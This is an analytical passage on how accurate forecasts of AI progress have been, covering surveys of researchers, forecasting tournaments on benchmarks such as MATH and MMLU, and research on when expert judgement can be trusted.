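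In 2023, researchers asked to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, in 2040. Those asked how likely HLMI was by a given year put a 50% chance 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2019, when asking for years shortened the forecasts by 57%. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so the AI Impacts team weights them equally.

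The 17-year gap between answers to the two wordings is larger than the 13-year fall in the forecast between 2022 and 2023. The fall still seems real, because both surveys mixed the two wordings. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Comparing surveys that use the same questions is safer than trusting the date from any one of them.

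Asking about "all occupations" instead of "all tasks" has an even larger effect, delaying the 50% date by 77 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022, 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024. Grace and colleagues suggest possible reasons. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science will continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents consider four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and name a job they think would be among the last to be automated. They may also be thinking of physical work or actual adoption by employers.

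Disruption seems unlikely to explain much of this gap, since respondents would have to expect many decades of it. A more plausible cause is that they were thinking about particular jobs, especially their own. In 2016, respondents with first degrees from North America gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 74 years. Their median estimate for automating the job of AI researcher alone was 124 years, 50 years longer. In 2023, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as among the last to be automated.

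The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, thinks many respondents make up an answer on the spot. He compares them to people in a 2010 poll who were more willing to let "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". A change of wording can sway people who don't have firm views. A researcher who builds vision software or robot arms may never have thought about when machines will do every job.

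The best check is to ask the same people again, as Zhang and colleagues did with 49 of the 2016 respondents. Their combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. A little over three years had passed between the surveys, so HLMI was now about 11 years further away than before. With so few people, this change could easily be chance. The respondents in each survey may share a rough sense of how distant HLMI is, but these results give little reason to think most of them hold a stable forecast of the year.

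### Scoring the 2016 task predictions

Nobody can score the HLMI dates properly yet, but the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In 2023, Alexander judged which of these AI had achieved and compared when it achieved them with the dates by which the experts had given it a 50% chance of doing so. He counted six tasks that AI achieved sooner than predicted and six that it achieved later or that were overdue, and called the experts' overall performance "just right".

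The years he lists also allow other totals. By his reckoning, AI had achieved 11 of the tasks. Six of these came four or five years early, including transcribing speech and writing simple Python code. Two came in the predicted year, and three came up to a year late. Another five were overdue:

- working in telephone banking
- beating the best StarCraft players
- beating the best Angry Birds players
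- learning Atari games in 20 minutes
- folding laundry

Translation was due in 2023 and hadn't happened when he wrote.

If only an exact match counts as right, the result is six early, two right and eight late, or nine late if translation is included. If finished tasks up to a year late also count as right, the result is six early, five right and five late, or six late with translation. Alexander may have counted the second way.

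The totals also depend on what counts as achieving a task. Three judges agreed that a program called Pluribus played poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2019, when it beat human players including a former champion. A stricter judge could have insisted on a tournament win, which would have turned an exactly correct forecast into a miss. Alexander's list has AI writing a good high-school history essay in 2023, exactly as predicted, but elsewhere in the article he says AI started writing such essays the year before. He also accepts that AI could explain its moves in a computer game by 2022, but someone else might want evidence that the explanation was the real reason for the move.

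The timing of the count matters too. All six early successes had predicted dates of 2026, as did nine other tasks. In 2023, Alexander could count a task with that date as early if it had already happened, but could not yet count any as late. Lehmann found the same distortion in questions with open deadlines.

A fairer check is to compare how many tasks the experts expected AI to achieve by 2023 with how many it had achieved by then. Both numbers were 11 out of 32, so the experts got the overall pace about right. But only five tasks were on both lists, and someone who picked 11 tasks at random would expect to get about four right. The experts were therefore barely better than chance at predicting which tasks would come first. AI Impacts' own scoring of the survey supports the same conclusion.

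A count that stops in 2023 may miss some of the largest errors. The 2016 experts didn't expect AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, until 2051, or to prove theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals until 2066. When AI Impacts asked again in 2022, respondents expected these milestones in 2027 and 2037. AI has improved quickly at mathematics since then, so the 2016 forecasts for mathematics were probably much too cautious.

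Alexander rates the 2022 respondents far lower than the 2016 ones. He counts nine tasks that came sooner than the 2022 respondents expected and none that came later. However, the earliest date they gave for any task was 2024, so no task could have come later than predicted when he checked.

Eight of the nine tasks were achieved before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance, which is stronger evidence against the forecasts. If the probabilities had been accurate, only about three of the 32 tasks would ever be achieved that early. The eight aren't independent, since ChatGPT alone achieved five tasks, but the misses were large. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and respondents had expected those five tasks to take between four and ten years.

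The researchers also gave future dates for tasks AI could already do. They expected the poker task to take until 2027, eight years after Pluribus did it. Some may have assumed that a question about an existing ability meant something harder. That can't explain their errors about the ChatGPT tasks, which AI could not yet do when they answered.

The 2016 experts may also have been lucky. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later, although six years had passed. Someone who always says a moderately hard task is about six years away would have looked well informed in 2016 and badly wrong in 2022.

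### Who answers

Most researchers who receive these surveys don't reply. The response rate was 21% in 2016, 20% in 2019 and 17% in 2022. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it had 1,580 left to analyze.

A low response rate can bias a survey if the people who reply have different expectations than the people who don't. The 2016 team tried to prevent this bias by keeping the survey short, offering payment and leaving the subject out of the invitation. It then compared respondents with a sample of people who hadn't replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. In the 2019 survey, respondents had published somewhat less influential work than non-respondents and were more likely to be academics. These comparisons didn't measure opinions,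 so they can't detect whether people who already worry about AI were more willing to reply.

The choice of whom to invite may matter more. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find people. If company researchers expect HLMI sooner, as AGI researchers did in the MIRI collection, including more of them would have made the published date earlier. The earlier date wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, since these companies may attract people who already expect AI soon.

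In the 2016 survey, respondents who took their first degrees in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who took them in North America expected it in 74. The mix of respondents could therefore shift the combined date even if nobody changed their mind. Seniority and citations didn't predict answers. The 2016 results were close to those of a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, who asked a wider group an almost identical question. His median dates were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, compared with 2057 in the 2016 survey.

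Katja Grace, who has led all four AI Impacts surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. The sampling seems more careful than critics of a 10% response rate might assume. But good sampling can only establish what researchers believe, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts in AI research may have no particular skill at forecasting.

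### The 2026 expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys the same group, which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. A separate group of superforecasters answers the same questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 expected AGI in 2050. The experts gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

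These dates all assume that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Before asking for dates, the institute asked how likely this was, and the median answer was 80%. A 50% chance by 2050 under that assumption is therefore only about a 40% chance overall, and the overall chance wouldn't reach 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is approximate, because medians from two separate questions don't combine exactly.

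The definition of AGI is also strict. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running it must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A system that beat the average lawyer, accountant and programmer would not qualify if it fell below the 90th percentile in even one occupation.

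In other ways, the panel's definition of AGI is easier to meet than HLMI, which includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. It is therefore odd that the panel's date, 2050, is eight years later than the 2042 date for HLMI, even before allowing for the 20% chance that the panel never agrees AGI has arrived. The panel contains different people and answered later, so the wording can't explain the whole difference, but the two dates are still estimates of different events. The panel also forecasts benchmark scores, which will allow its judgement to be tested sooner.

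Some researchers think AGI is already here if it is defined more loosely. A small online poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026 defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said such a system already exists, and another 24% expected one within two years.

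## Forecasts of benchmarks and milestones that have been scored

Forecasting tournaments cover outcomes that anyone can check within a few years, such as the best score on a benchmark by a fixed date, while surveys of researchers mostly cover events that may be decades away. Tournaments also often pay prizes for accuracy. In the best-known contests on AI, forecasters greatly underestimated progress, but some lesser-known results show forecasters overestimating it.

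### The 2019 Metaculus tournament

In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with deadlines between six months and more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Prieto scored the combined forecast that Metaculus calculates from its users' predictions, as it stood when each question closed.

Each forecast was a spread of probabilities, so Prieto tested for bias by checking where in the spread the true value fell. If forecasts are unbiased, the true value should fall in the upper half about half the time and in the top tenth about a tenth of the time. Forecasts were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power and paper counts, and chance is unlikely to explain this split. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly lower than forecast, but this could easily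 be luck.

The forecasts weren't very informative either. Prieto used a log score, which rewards forecasters for putting probability close to the true value. A forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. Although the tournament offered cash prizes, its forecasts averaged only 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the numerical questions Metaculus had resolved. About 30% of the tournament forecasts scored below zero. In an earlier series of AI questions, a smaller group of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions, with no sign of bias. Their questions were different, so their better score may not reflect better judgement.

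When the tournament forecasts were too high, they were often much too high. The actual result fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than it fell between the 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have fallen between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th. Forecasts made about two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead.

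Most of these questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the tournament provides little evidence of how well people forecast the years that followed.

### The jump on MATH

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays its forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score AI systems would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Another, MMLU, contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from school to professional level. The other two test computer vision.

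The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, they had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely. On MMLU they expected an increase from 44% to 57%, and the result was 68%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. Their forecasts for vision were more accurate. They expected 73% for recognising actions in videos, and the result was 75%. For recognising images altered to fool the system, they expected 70% and the result was 67%.

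The forecasters had expected MATH scores to reach about 52% in June 2025, but progress they thought would take four years took less than one. By the start of 2025 the record was 94.8%, and Metaculus resolved Barnett's question *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021) at that figure.

Timing explains much of the size of the 2022 miss. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model whose developers published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. An earlier deadline would only have delayed the underestimate, though, because the forecasts for later years were also far too low.

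The platform alone probably doesn't explain the forecasters' error. The prizes came to roughly $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software stopped forecasters from entering very wide ranges. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded group that had no such limits, to forecast the MATH score for 2026. Minerva's score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, four years early.

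Sarma and colleagues cite the contest as evidence that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. The evidence about experts is much weaker. Steinhardt explains in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that it came from his own expectations and hallway conversations, since his colleagues hadn't recorded any forecasts.

The following year, Steinhardt had recorded forecasts to compare, including his own. By 30 June 2023, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the forecasts he had made in July 2022, so he was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did a little better. The MATH result fell within the range Hypermind's forecasters gave, but they were again far too low on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing methods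 could reach 74.2%.

Steinhardt became more hopeful that experts can forecast well with some practice and a reason to try. When he checked his reasoning, he found that most of the improvement on MMLU had come from larger models, as he had expected. On MATH, he had identified most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that developers would also train larger models on more data. This is useful evidence about one careful forecaster, but it covers only two questions, and he had just seen how badly the previous year's forecasts turned out.

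The 2023 result on MATH also depended on the rules. The median forecast in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, about seven points too high. The paper that set the record described another method that added about ten percentage points, but it used training data that the rules didn't allow. If that method had counted, the record would have been almost 80% and the forecast slightly too low.

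### Superforecasters, experts and simple rules

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much broader. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and try to change one another's minds. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results, as the institute later calculated them.

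| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were also too cautious, but they gave the actual results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the Olympiad forecasts were scored as answers to a yes-or-no question, the Brier scores would be about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, where 1 is the worst possible score.

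Part of the difference may come from which forecasters knew about recent results. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt attributes this to their not having accounted for Minerva, whose result came out as the round was ending. Their later forecasts were much higher.

The experts' advantage disappears when all 38 questions are counted. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. One reason may be the climate questions, on which the experts and superforecasters both expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon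 dioxide captured from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have understood language models better, or they may have shared the climate experts' tendency to expect a lot from their own field, and AI happened to progress quickly. Four AI results are too few to show which explanation is right.

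Both groups outperformed educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, but neither outperformed "no change" or "continue the trend". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was still only weak evidence that these medians beat "no change", and none that they beat "continue the trend".

The simple rules benefited from questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities. Predicting "no change" would have been wrong on all four AI questions in the table, so the rules' results don't show that they would have predicted AI progress better than the experts.

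The organisers also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risk to trust. If the most accurate short-run forecasters had agreed about the danger of AI, their view would have deserved more weight, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy may still help predict who will be accurate over the next few years, and the questions due in 2030 will test that. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

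Another forecast for 2030 already looks doubtful. According to Planned Obsolescence, both the superforecasters and the experts expected the most expensive AI training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the superforecasters expected spending to grow 6% to 11% a year and the experts 6% to 20%, while the research group Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%. By contrast, forecasters in the 2019 tournament overestimated growth in computing power, though mainly that of supercomputers.

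### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about what would happen in AI that year. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, found that the respondents were far from typical. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If people with such views tend to overestimate short-term progress, their forecasts for 2025 should have been too high.

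| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Somewhat high |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Somewhat low |
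| FrontierMath: very difficult mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |

Two of the starting values rose sharply while the survey was open, because OpenAI announced results for its new o3 model. About two-thirds of the people on the final leaderboard made their forecasts after the announcement. They could see that the FrontierMath score had already jumped from 2% to 24%, so predicting 40% was much less daring.

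The accuracy of the RE-Bench forecast is also less certain than it looks, because the result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher. On OSWorld, Epoch AI called the forecast "fairly close" when the best known score was 66.3%. It later corrected the score to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error.

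Epoch AI read some forecasters' explanations. Many of those whose Cybench forecasts were too low had noted how hard the tasks were but had not extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at cybersecurity tasks might also be good at cyberattacks. This second group may have judged models' abilities correctly but misjudged what companies would report.

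Revenue was the largest miss, partly because the survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and the true total by December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. The rest is because forecasters underestimated growth, which was about 4.8 times.

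Respondents overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. They expected the share of Americans who name technology as the main problem to rise by about 1.5 percentage points, but it rose by less than 0.2.

The survey also covered the danger ratings that OpenAI gives its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to conclude much from. On weapons, many forecasters doubted that a model could invent a new kind of threat, and they gave too little thought to whether the rating could rise because a model helped people with only basic training.

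Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. The accuracy of the benchmark forecasts therefore doesn't support the naive reading, described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, that AI is roughly on track for HLMI in 2030. The two groups can agree about next year's scores while disagreeing about how much those scores matter.

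Three of the AI Futures Project's staff, who generally expect AGI soon, ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 forecasters. They did well on Cybench and public concern. They did worst, relative to other forecasters, on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress.

### Forecasts for 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has had less success with benchmarks. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That score already exceeds the 2026 forecast and matches the 2030 forecast about five years early.

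The miss is smaller when counted in problems. One reader pointed out that this version of the test had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 14% corresponds to about two. When the panel answered, no model had solved more than one, but the top four models had solved three different problems between them. Each problem adds almost seven percentage points to the score, so a handful of them can make a forecast badly wrong.

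In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the 80% time horizon for the end of the year. This is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

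That was enough to pass the public's forecast and come within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year. The record can't go down, so all three medians will probably be too low. The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months, but the UK AI Security Institute estimated in May that it was doubling closer to every four. Nobody can score the top end of the forecasts until the year is over.

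The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made forecasts that were harder to score. In January 2026 she described ten tasks in games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of the five easier tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. In August she reviewed the forecasts with the help of two AI models in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

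AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks. Models had finished a Pokémon game without special training for it, and several had achieved perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Two other results were arguable:

- A model could probably make a simple story game with two hours of play, but Cotra suspected that the published examples had involved more human help than her rules allowed.
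- Models had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but might not have been able to write a paper about the work that a top journal would accept. This was one of the harder tasks.

It was unclear whether AI could plan a child's birthday party, and AI was still far from being able to plan a 100-guest wedding. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

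The count itself doesn't show this. Her probabilities imply that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by December (five at 80% and five at 20%). At a steady pace, it would have completed about three by mid-August, and the actual number was between two and four. Her estimate rests on how close the remaining tasks seem, which is reasonable to consider but depends heavily on her judgement. Checking early also raises Lehmann's problem, since a task can count as done in August but not as missed until the end of the year.

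### Is AI progress usually underestimated?

Forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low more often than too high. The largest errors were in forecasts made in 2021 and 2022, before most people had seen what larger language models could do. The 2023 forecasts were much more accurate. In the 2025 survey, two of the five benchmark forecasts were close, two were low and one was high. Large underestimates still happen, as in the panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro.

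There is less evidence that superforecasters are always the most cautious. They were in 2022, but by spring 2026 the panel's superforecasters expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected it. Both groups' members change between exercises, so a comparison from 2022 may be a poor guide to superforecasters today.

The accuracy of forecasts depends on the subject at least as much as on the year. Forecasters overestimated supercomputers, paper counts, public concern and progress on images designed to fool AI. Planned Obsolescence found a similar split in the 2016 survey of researchers, where game-playing and robotics advanced more slowly than expected and language and programming advanced faster. Prieto considered, but had doubts about, the idea that AI surprises people on benchmarks while its effects on the world lag behind. The 2025 revenue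 figures are strong evidence against that idea, because even unusually bullish forecasters expected only about half of what AI companies earned.

Critics can reasonably object that these conclusions rest on a few questions whose answers are linked. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same improvements in language models helped produce all four of the AI results, so someone who missed those improvements would get every question wrong. Treating the four results as independent would make the forecasters look far worse than they were, since the superforecasters' probabilities would then imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

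The links between the results excuse the forecasters only up to a point, because the chance of all four can't be greater than the chance of the least likely one, Olympiad gold. The superforecasters put that at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. These are group figures, which won't match any one person's beliefs, but they suggest that the superforecasters made a real mistake, while the experts may have been somewhat unlucky.

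The choice of benchmarks also matters, because people tend to write forecasting questions about tests that current systems fail. Once scores are near the top, there is little left to predict. MATH's creators, for example, thought that larger models alone wouldn't be enough to make substantial progress on it. A record score of 7% can rise a long way but can't fall, so most surprises on such a test will be upward. Cotra adds that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI. For these reasons, benchmarks are a poor sample of AI progress in general. This doesn't excuse the forecasts, because the forecasters knew the starting score and could have allowed for a jump. In 2025 some forecasters did allow for one on SWE-bench Verified, reasoning that scores climb quickly once they pass the halfway point, and their forecasts were too high.

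Flawed tasks may have contributed to that overestimate. Epoch AI doubted this, citing analyses that put the share of faulty problems at 5% to 10%. But in February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem might have scored only about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%. Faulty tests lower scores, so they can't explain why forecasters underestimated progress elsewhere. Leaked problems could be one reason, because a model that has seen the answers in training may score higher than its ability warrants. OpenAI's audit found evidence of such leaks too.

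## Lack of feedback as a cause of poor forecasts

Someone who forecasts next year's best score on a benchmark will know within a year how far off the forecast was. Someone who forecasts human-level AI may have to wait decades. A common explanation for poor AI forecasts starts from this difference:

1. Expert judgement becomes reliable only where events follow regular patterns and experts quickly learn of their mistakes.
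2. Human-level AI will arrive once, and until it does nobody can learn how far off their date was.
3. So people who are skilled at building AI need not be any good at predicting when it will reach human level.

Armstrong and Sotala argued in 2012 that lack of feedback contributes to poor AI forecasts. They thought the 95 predictions they analyzed confirmed this, because experts' dates were so similar to non-experts'. The spreadsheet error removed that support, so the argument now rests on psychological research on experts in other fields.

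### When experts can be trusted

Psychologists long disagreed about how good experts' judgement is. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, suggested that they disagreed because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive researchers had studied experts in fields such as physics, where the subject matter does not change.

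In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, although Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement and Klein much of his studying skilled fire commanders. The situation must contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units seem to meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, and the later results showed whether they were right. Stock pickers have no such cues, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help to predict it. The two conditions are connected because, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience gives accurate feedback only if the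 task is predictable.

Some parts of a job can meet these conditions when others don't. A financial analyst may be able to judge whether a firm will do well but not whether its shares are cheap. Similarly, an AI researcher who has run hundreds of experiments may have a good sense of which one will work next, but no special insight into when machines will match people. Kahneman warns that quick feedback on short-term work can also make professionals overconfident about the long term.

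These conditions apply to intuition, meaning judgements made without explicit reasoning. They are a more serious problem for someone who answers a survey question in a minute than for someone who calculates a date from stated assumptions. Armstrong and Sotala found that a surprising number of predictions rested on little more than the forecaster's feelings.

### Two forecasts compared

Armstrong and Sotala drew on work by Shanteau and by Kahneman and Klein to list ten properties of tasks that experts tend to do well. The table applies the list to two forecasts.

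| Property that helps experts | Best benchmark score, one year ahead | Human-level AI, thirty years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The subject stays the same | Partly: the test is fixed but the systems change | No: the systems and research methods all change |
| The judgement is about things, not behaviour | Partly: companies choose what to publish | Partly: investors and governments affect the pace |
| Experts agree on what they are judging | Mostly: the test and past scores are public | No: they understand "human-level" differently |
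| The problem is predictable | Somewhat: trends often continue, with occasional jumps | Unknown |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |
| The task repeats | Yes: there are many benchmarks, and new scores every year | No |
| Feedback is available | Within a year | After decades |
| Objective analysis is possible | Yes: anyone can plot past scores | Very little: there is no agreed scale of progress |
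| The problem splits into parts | Yes | Yes, but some parts may be missing |
| Experts have tools to help them | Some, such as trend lines | Few, and none with a record of success |

The two tasks differ most in repetition, feedback and the scope for objective analysis. They differ little in how much they depend on human behaviour, and people tolerate errors in both. Armstrong and Sotala considered this tolerance the only factor that clearly favours people who forecast human-level AI.

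Even people who forecast benchmarks get little practice compared with other professionals. Someone who forecasts ten benchmarks a year will have only 100 results after a decade, while Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters need 10,000 hours of practice. Feedback is also useless to people who don't write their forecasts down, and Steinhardt's colleagues had not done so before the score on MATH jumped in 2022. The two forecasts Steinhardt recorded for 2023 turned out well, but this is only weak evidence that feedback improves forecasts.

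### Political experts

The best-known evidence against experts' long-range forecasts is a large study of political forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005. Kahneman and Klein took it to show that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, and concluded that "the task is simply impossible".

The scores Muehlhauser lists are less damning. Experts' probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points on forecasts one or two years ahead, and by about 16 points on longer ones, mostly three to five years ahead. Their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes at the shorter range and 13% at the longer. For people forecasting outside their own field, the figures were 14% and 13%. The experts' small advantage therefore disappeared within five years, but accuracy fell only slightly. Tetlock also asked about events up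 to 25 years away, but by 2005 only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so his results could not show that such long-range forecasts must fail.

The target dates for some of those longer forecasts have since passed. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasters judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and in 1997 they also judged how likely national borders were to change. They spent about a minute on each country.

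On nuclear weapons, the experts' average Brier score was 0.034 and the non-experts' was 0.057. Someone who knew how often countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which ones, would have scored about 0.08. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors also grew about 2.5 times faster on borders than on nuclear weapons as the forecasts extended further into the future.

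The nuclear result is evidence against the claim that expertise is useless without quick feedback, because nobody could have practised on 25-year forecasts. The experts may have known more about which governments wanted a bomb and what stood in their way. They were also less alarmist. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

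This is weak evidence about AI. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear experts, and just three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasts a chance of being accurate. And nuclear experts could study countries that had already built a bomb, while AI forecasters have no earlier cases of human-level AI to study.

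### Why old forecasts teach so little

A large collection of old forecasts on many subjects would be a better test. Muehlhauser looked for one for Open Philanthropy, which makes long-range forecasts about its own grants, and gave seven reasons he learned so little. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, and the data needed to judge some of the precise ones was hard to find. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and often had little incentive to be accurate. Their forecasts usually couldn't be compared with those of a simple forecasting rule, because none was available. Where one method seemed to work better than another, the studies couldn't show why, and it was unclear whether the lessons would apply to Open Philanthropy's own forecasts.

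He then commissioned a new study, with a target of at least 400 forecasts, but its scoring caused further problems because it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985, and the study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972. Another forecast was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the study counted the forecast as a failure because the rate had reached 55% in 1985.

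We therefore don't know how quickly accuracy usually falls beyond ten years, and there is little more evidence that it collapses than that it doesn't. The faults Muehlhauser found also help explain why forecasters haven't improved, since nobody can learn from a forecast that was too vague to be proved wrong or that no one checked.

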